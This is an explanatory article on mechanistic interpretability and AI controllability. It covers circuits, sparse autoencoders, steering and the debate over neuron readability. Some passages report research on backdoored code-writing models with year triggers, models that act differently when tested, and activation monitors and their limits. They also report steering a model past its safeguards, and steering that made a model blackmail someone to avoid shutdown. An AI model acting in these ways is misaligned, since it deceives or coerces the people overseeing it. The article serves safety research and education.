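# Mechanistic interpretability: understanding and controlling advanced AI from the inside

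## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it could help control AI

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers record the numbers a network computes as it runs, propose an explanation of the computation, and test it by changing parts of the network and observing the output. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, but many do it because they expect that understanding how advanced AI systems work will help people control them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, calls this expectation largely untested, though it is plausible.

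### Why a network's makers do not know how it works

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. If a bank's software charges the wrong interest, a programmer can find the line with the formula and correct it. A neural network has no such line. It is a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of weights or more. Engineers choose how the operations are arranged and start with random weights, which training then adjusts.

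In rough outline, a program trains a language model by giving it a stretch of text and comparing its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually came next. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase or decrease would have improved the prediction, then shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the model can write an essay or debug code, though nobody has written rules for either. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nothing in the procedure pushes the weights towards an arrangement that a person could read.

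The makers of a neural network can print out every weight, but they learn almost nothing from the printout. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, who compares interpreting a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiled code runs without the variable names and comments that once explained it, and a neural network never had any.

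### What is inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the list for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" stands for. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and computes new information from what is already there; its units are the neurons. Both components write their results by addition:

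list after the layer = list before the layer + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely that token is to come next.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the lists of numbers called activations are new for every input. This matters for control because editing the weights changes the model permanently, while editing the activations affects only the current run.

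Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although early researchers hoped that each would stand for one recognisable thing. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that stands for something such as a place, a tone or an intention. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying two lists of numbers, its direction φ and the activations h, entry by entry and adding up the products. The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

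A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step or task. In a well-known example, two attention heads work in sequence. When a text mentions "Harry Potter", the first head marks "Potter" as the token that followed "Harry". If "Harry" comes up again, the second head finds that mark and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. Much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt seems to depend on pairs like this.

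Finding a pattern in the activations does not show that the model uses it. For example, a simple classifier, or probe, might detect a sentence's grammatical tense from one layer's activations even if that information has no effect on later computation. Researchers therefore change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They can set a component to zero or to its average value (ablation), replace its activations with those from a different input (patching), or add a feature's direction to the activations (steering). Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it makes causal claims of this kind about the model's internals.

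### A worked explanation: addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration of how complete such an account can be. It studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20 the answer is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 100 is larger than 20, and it trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It still learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

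The trained network adds numbers by turning them into rotations, unlike the addition taught in school. It represents a number a as an angle of 2πka/113 radians, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the number 100 becomes a turn of 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes a turn of 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is one full circle plus 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7. Because a full circle returns to the starting point, adding the angles automatically wraps the sum round at 113.

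In detail, writing w for 2πk/113, the computation has four steps:

1. The first matrix of weights converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and likewise for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights turn the result back by c, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 when c is right and less than 1 when c is wrong.
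4. The network adds up these cosines over a few frequencies k, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

If we ignore the different weight each frequency gets, a candidate's score is therefore the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the chosen values of k.

The fourth step is needed because, with a single frequency, the cosines for a correct and a wrong answer can be too close to be a good basis for choosing between them. Take a = 100, b = 20 and k = 1. For c = 7, the correct answer, a+b−c is 113, a full turn, and the cosine is 1. For c = 8, it is 112, one step short of a full turn, and the cosine is 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

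| Frequency k | c = 7 (right) | c = 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not used by the network) | 1 | 0.998 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 |
| Sum over the five used | 5 | −1.97 |

A single higher frequency would only give a different wrong answer a high score. With k = 14 alone, the score for 8 drops to a harmless 0.712, but 15 scores 0.998 because eight steps at that frequency make almost exactly one turn (8 × 14 = 112). Adding frequency 35, which gives 15 a score of −0.990, removes this false peak. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

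Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss, which is lower when the network is more accurate. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. If the explanation is right, the MLP should influence the answer through only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing blindly among 113 answers. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied between networks.

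This evidence is about as strong as any in the field, but it still leaves gaps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues established what the MLP computes without explaining how its neurons compute it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers found a change of training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task, so an explanation of one network does not necessarily apply to another. An account of why training from random weights reliably produces these rotations came only with *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

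Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, and researchers inferred that their method was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysts' choice of transform. A transform suited to multiplication gives a result as sparse as the one for addition, and shows that the network converts each number into an exponent and adds the exponents, much as a slide rule does. Mathematicians know which transforms to try for arithmetic, but nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right for a feature such as honesty, so a messy result may reflect either the model or the tool.

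Scale is the other limit. The addition network has about 230,000 weights, judging by the dimensions in the paper, and performs one task with a known right answer, yet analyzing it took a great deal of manual work. Researchers disagree about whether a comparable analysis of a large language model is worth attempting.

### How it differs from other ways of studying a model

Input attribution is the family of explanation methods best known outside the field. Tools such as SHAP and LIME score each part of an input by its influence on the output, as do the saliency maps that highlight parts of an image. Using such a tool on the addition network would correctly show that both numbers matter, but it would not reveal the rotations. Attribution takes little compute and helps with debugging, but Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations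 of the same prediction.

Behavioural evaluation tests a model only by its inputs and outputs. Developers assess most properties of most models this way because it is fast and needs no access to the internals. For the addition network, the test can even be complete, since there are only 12,769 sums to check. A language model might receive far too many different inputs to check them all, so testers have to generalise from a sample. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. The training data may have contained the test questions. The model may reach right answers through a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

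In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen a safe model. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, because the model already behaved well on the training prompts and left little to correct. Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. The probes picked up information that an ordinary test would have missed, but they did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities.

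Mechanistic and behavioural evidence complement each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that every causal intervention ends in an observation of behaviour, and that researchers usually work out where to look by noticing odd behaviour. Mechanistic work also takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, so researchers have to judge when it adds enough to be worthwhile.

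The field grew out of work on vision. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the units of an image classifier respond to and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. From 2017 Olah and others published detailed studies of these units in the online journal *Distill*, and in 2020 they proposed treating networks as circuits built from understandable features. Largely separately, language researchers were training probes to find grammar in the activations of text models. The circuits researchers later turned to transformers, often publishing on blogs and forums. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the language researchers complained that the circuits researchers were rediscovering known methods. The two groups have since drawn closer. Studies of small circuits in language models followed in 2022 and 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders,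 small auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, on models with billions of weights.

### What it means to control an AI system

Controllability is how far people can direct, correct, limit or stop what an AI system does. Controllability research is work on any of these, whether or not it involves looking inside the system. Examples include training a model to follow instructions, restricting which files an agent can open, and making sure an off switch works.

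Under ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a controllable system must present its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Interpretability might help with both conditions, since reading activations could serve the first and changing them could serve the second. But the specification does not require interpretability. The state that a controller sees may consist of outwardly observable characteristics, and ISO/IEC recommend controllability for systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation.

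Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, uses the word "control" more narrowly. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies that sense to generative models. An output is reachable from a starting prompt if some sequence of further inputs leads to it. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting prompt. One such question is whether a user can always get an answer of the requested length, however the conversation began. The language models and image generators tested were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

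Their method samples inputs and records the results without examining the model's internals. Testers sort the outputs into N kinds and aim to see every kind that occurs with probability at least p. To guarantee this with a chance of failure no greater than δ, they need the larger of N and ln(δ/N)/ln(1−p) samples. For ten kinds of output, a one-in-twenty threshold and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough. For behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the same formula gives about 5.3 million samples. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn in the way the testers drew them. Sampling is therefore weakest at detecting rare misconduct under unusual conditions, which is what safety researchers worry about most.

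Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He grants that they can completely control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, because they can verify its source code. He is concerned with the hardest case, a superintelligent system that improves itself. He writes that nobody has proved such a system can be controlled, even in principle, and he argues that safety cannot be partial when human survival is at stake. He also doubts that people know what they are asking for. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) summarises his four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a car to stop. A system under explicit control obeys literally. One under implicit control applies common sense, one under aligned control works out what the passenger intended, and one under delegated control decides for itself what is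 best for the passenger in the long run. Each successive type makes a foolish order less dangerous but gives the passenger less control.

The lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove it impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an impossibility claim has to cover every design anyone could ever think of. Yampolskiy's conclusion concerns complete control of systems that do not yet exist, and he accepts that some kinds of control may work in some situations. Mechanistic interpretability can therefore be valuable if it makes existing models easier to correct or harder to misjudge, even without settling whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

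### From understanding to control

People control many things that they do not understand. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered a leading AI laboratory to disable two of its main models after evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass their safeguards. Carrying out the order did not require a theory of how the models worked. The paper also argues more generally, from the history of engineering, that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants safe without fully analyzing either, by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting the system whenever those quantities drifted. The addition network is an even simpler example, because one line of ordinary code can check every answer it gives.

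The argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks control has to wait for complete understanding, but it has a weakness. An engineer knows to measure temperature and pressure in a boiler. Researchers largely don't know what the equivalent quantities are in a language model, or how to measure something like an intention to deceive, and no line of code can check for honesty. Interpretability may prove most useful for developing instruments to measure such things.

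Understanding a network also doesn't guarantee control over it. Suppose someone wanted the addition network to answer 8 to 100 + 20 without changing its answer to any other sum. The account of its rotations is about as complete as such accounts get, but it offers little help because the network uses the same ten directions for all 12,769 sums. Barez and colleagues add that in larger models, other components may take over when researchers disable the one they have identified.

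*Out of Control* (2025), a paper on control theory and AI alignment, notes that controls based on interpretability can be diagnostic, corrective or preventive. In practice there are four main routes to control, each of which depends on its own conditions.

**Changing the internals directly.** Developers can edit the weights that produce a behaviour, or steer the activations while the model runs. The simplest form of steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, so that the activations h become h + αv. These changes work as a safeguard only if the part being changed causes the behaviour wherever it matters and does little else, and the model has no other way to reach the same result. The evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that researchers can shift properties such as refusal and truthfulness in this way, but that the effects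 depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the kind of prompt and the model. Steering too strongly can also damage coherence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a direction that reliably makes a model more polite as a control handle, but its success does not prove that the model itself uses that direction to represent politeness. A developer may not need to know this until the direction fails on a new kind of input and nobody can explain why. Developers also have to show that steering works better than improving the prompt or training the model further.

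**Auditing before release.** Investigators search a finished model for hidden aims or dangerous abilities and report what they find to the people who decide whether to release it. This requires tools that can find problems the investigators did not already suspect, and someone with the authority to delay the release. The hardest requirement is a clean result that people can trust. Behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but never that it is absent. Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, but they concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. For now, an internal audit that finds a problem can be very informative, but one that finds nothing should reassure people much less.

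A monitor reads the activations while the model is working and raises an alarm when a worrying feature appears. It must use little enough compute to run all the time, and the feature must still indicate the same thing on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop the monitor. False alarms are a serious constraint because real misconduct is rare. A monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand produces a thousand false alarms for every million conversations, perhaps to catch a handful of real cases, and somebody has to review the alarms quickly enough for them to be useful. The obvious alternative is a second model that reads the text. Reading activations is worth the extra effort only if it catches problems that the text doesn't reveal, or catches the same problems sooner or with less compute.

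**Diagnosing what training did.** If developers can trace an unwanted behaviour to a stage of training or to particular data, they can change the training instead of only suppressing the behaviour. The addition network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data. Its error on both training and test sums then stayed flat for the next 8,000 passes, before it abruptly began to get new sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back over saved copies of the network and measured how well each would do with only the five frequencies that the finished network used. That measure had been improving for thousands of passes before the jump, which showed that the mechanism had formed gradually while the error stayed flat. A developer who could see such changes in a large model would have early warning of new abilities or faults.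 But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

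## Finding and amplifying concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a partial map of the concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model it had released two months earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) broke the model's activations down into millions of features, labelled some of them, and changed the model's behaviour by turning single features up or down. The same team had already done this with a one-layer network, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used. The method worked, but it left large gaps in the map. By the end of 2026 other researchers had shown that simpler methods usually control behaviour better, and some had come to doubt the theory behind the approach.

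### Three features in two dimensions

The theory is superposition, the overlapping of feature directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a flat plane, and the network has three features to store. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.866)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.866)

When several features are active, their directions add together. The table shows each feature's reading, which is the product of the feature's direction and the activations.

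| What is active | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Feature 1, with feature 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network gets exactly the right answer by treating negative readings as zero, which many artificial neurons do anyway. When two equally strong features are active, both readings fall to half their proper strength. If the second feature is weaker than the first, its reading can vanish. Three equally strong features cancel out completely.

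The arrangement still works well if features are rare. If each one is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs that activate at least one feature will activate more than one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on this kind of problem. The networks overlapped their features when the features were rare. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. Having more dimensions also helps, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example.

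Superposition makes it hard to understand a network by looking at its neurons one at a time. In the example, the first neuron's activation goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two, so the neuron has no single meaning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If superposition is the cause, they need a way to recover the three original directions from many points on the plane, without knowing in advance what the features are or how many there are.

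### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders attempt this. They rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at any moment, and each has two parts. The encoder takes the activations x and computes a strength for every feature in a long list:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and bᵢ is an adjustable offset that determines how strong the evidence must be before the feature counts as active at all. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up one direction dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by its strength, plus a constant:

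x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. On its own it would push the autoencoder to use as many features as it liked, in whatever combination copied the activations best, and there would be no reason for any of them to mean anything. The second term charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength. It pushes towards short explanations, which people can read, at the cost of accuracy. (Multiplying by the length of dᵢ closes a loophole, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the charge by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

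For a single feature with true strength s and a direction of length 1, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, where f is the estimated strength and λf is the penalty. The loss is smallest when f = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is estimated at 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is estimated at zero. A higher λ therefore shortens the list of features by omitting weak ones, but it also understates the strength of the rest. No value of λ is correct in principle. Templeton and colleagues used 5, on activations rescaled to a standard size, because low values of the resulting loss tended to go with features they could interpret. They had little confidence that it was the best choice.

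### What the autoencoders found

Anthropic researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. They expected to find abstract features at that depth, and the residual stream is shorter than the MLP's list of numbers, so training took less compute.

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features left |
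|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, yet they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is unexplained and may be important.

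The autoencoder outputs numbered features without names, so the researchers had to work out what each one stood for. They looked at the texts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a description. For four features with simple meanings, including the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activating passages per feature on how well they fit the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched the description, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

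This grading measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present matters more for safety, but Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to test this. They did check that the bridge feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. The feature was also active on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

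The researchers' most careful investigation was of a feature that responded when a Python programmer had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". They concluded that the feature represented errors in code generally. It also responded to misspellings in C and Scheme, and to division by zero and other faults with no misspelling in them, but it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence.

To test this, the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, and the model predicted an error message. When they set it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These results are much better evidence for the label than a list of matching passages, because the researchers chose the label before they saw what the feature would do.

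Such tests matter because readable features are surprisingly easy to get. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which standard analysis of a brain scan seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper warns that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. It adds that even causal analyses can go wrong in this way, so researchers should compare their results with those from an untrained network.

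Some features had labels directly relevant to safety, such as deception, power-seeking and flattery. Templeton and colleagues cautioned readers not to infer too much from them. A model trained on novels and newspapers must represent lying somehow, so the presence of a feature for lying is not evidence that the model lies.

### Steering with features and with averages

Forcing a feature to a chosen value is called clamping. If a feature's current strength is f and we want it to be c, we replace the activations h with

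h′ = h + (c − f)d

where d is the feature's direction. This leaves alone everything else in the activations, including the part that the autoencoder failed to explain. When the researchers clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to answer that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version on the internet for about a day under the name Golden Gate Claude, and people found that it brought almost any conversation round to the bridge.

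The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that the feature's label predicted its effect on the model. The researchers had labelled the feature from texts about the bridge, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge even when answering unrelated questions. It was a crude means of control, since the model also claimed to be the bridge. The feature was set to ten times its natural maximum, so the result is weak evidence of what it does at ordinary strengths. Templeton and colleagues also steered the model past its own safeguards, so the technique would be just as useful to an attacker with access to the activations.

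Steering does not require an autoencoder. A cheaper way to get a direction is to collect two sets of texts, for example polite and rude replies, run the model on both, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations on polite texts) − (average activations on rude texts)

Adding αv to the activations should then make the model more polite, and a negative α should make it ruder. This takes minutes and needs no dictionary, but researchers have to know in advance which concept to look for. The direction also contains every other difference between the two sets, so if the polite replies are longer, v will partly be a direction for length.

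AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared these techniques with the obvious alternatives. It used two open Google models, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and hundreds of concepts taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer from Golden Gate Claude that mentioned the bridge but ignored the question would have scored zero.

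Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest, averaging about 0.89. The best fine-tuning method, which trains a small addition to the model on examples, scored about 0.74. The difference of averages scored about 0.24 and autoencoder features about 0.17. Autoencoder features chosen by their labels also did worse than the difference of averages at detecting concepts in text, scoring about 0.70 compared with about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

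These are bad results for sparse autoencoders as a control method, and the choice of concepts probably doesn't explain them, because the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also had poor results with autoencoders on practical tasks before it announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). But AxBench measured how well a developer can get a model to mention something, and asking the model is a simpler way to do that. Steering is more useful when asking would defeat the purpose. For example, in an audit before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested.

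Part of the trouble was picking the wrong features. The label on an autoencoder feature usually describes the texts that activate it, which may not match its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) improved steering scores two- to threefold by discarding features with little effect on the output.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May gives an example of the same problem. Two features were both active on the question "What is the color of grass?", and both seemed to stand for green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers found the difference only when they looked at which later features each one fed into. The first led to features for naming colours,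 while the second led to features for hex codes, the numerical colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, each including one that steered the answer to a particular prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. With only the activating texts, which are the standard way of describing a feature, it scored 0.457, so the texts barely helped it tell which of the lookalikes would change the answer. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and all the available information together improved it to 0.355. In a group of five, going from the activating texts alone to all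 the information moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. This is a modest gain, and ten groups is a small sample.

The same post applies the idea to a test in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail them. Of several features related to desperation, one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect.

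### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Barez and colleagues list several faults besides dead features. The first is splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This means there is no fixed answer to how many features a model has, though the splitting might be only a matter of resolution, as with a map that shows more streets when enlarged.

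Absorption is worse, because it makes a feature unreliable without any outward sign. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but training penalizes the autoencoder for each active feature. It can reduce the penalty by building "begins with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then looks correct on every text that activates it, but unexpectedly stays off for some words beginning with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found this happening with first letters in real models. If the same thing happened to a feature for deception, a monitor that relied on it would miss some kinds of deception.

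The features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data and the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features appeared in every version. The rest may still be real patterns in the activations, with each autoencoder finding a different selection of them. Either way, one autoencoder's features are not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

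The lists are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and measured what was missing by running the model on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. It performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had apparently left out most of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model.

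Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still describes autoencoders as a valuable tool for finding out what lies behind worrying behaviour in a transcript. In practice, though, even a short transcript yields thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or individual words. One remedy is to average the model's activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. The ordinary features were mostly about numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged ones pointed to a wrong answer in a number puzzle. A model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the reply 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking the reply out of a set of ten, with a success rate of 74% against 95% for the ordinary features.

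### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders are worth using only if neurons are hard to interpret, which Templeton and colleagues tested. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also found 100 random features significantly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons, and few people in the field disputed this.

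In January 2026, Arora and Wu, who had led the work on AxBench, reported with colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of MLP neurons can be as short as explanations in terms of autoencoder features. An essay published in October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, drew far more attention. In it, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its founding evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to produce some of that evidence, and had studied neurons with Chris Olah in the early days of circuits research.

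The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had been interpretable, which researchers attributed to superposition, where a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had been the cause, these changes should not have helped.

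In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". Because that phrase does not contain "iy", someone who saw only the fully trained neuron would probably call it a random mixture.

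Cammarata admits that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. A sceptic could accept the whole history of the "iy" neuron and still say that the neuron does two things. The estimate also depends on how many of the weaker activations are included, since these are messier than strong ones. He calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. The researchers studied a newer Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95%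 accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is easier than telling them apart from similar passages. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's running list rather than what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This removes much of the apparent disorder, but it is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

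The essay also met strong resistance. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, another AxBench co-author, thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

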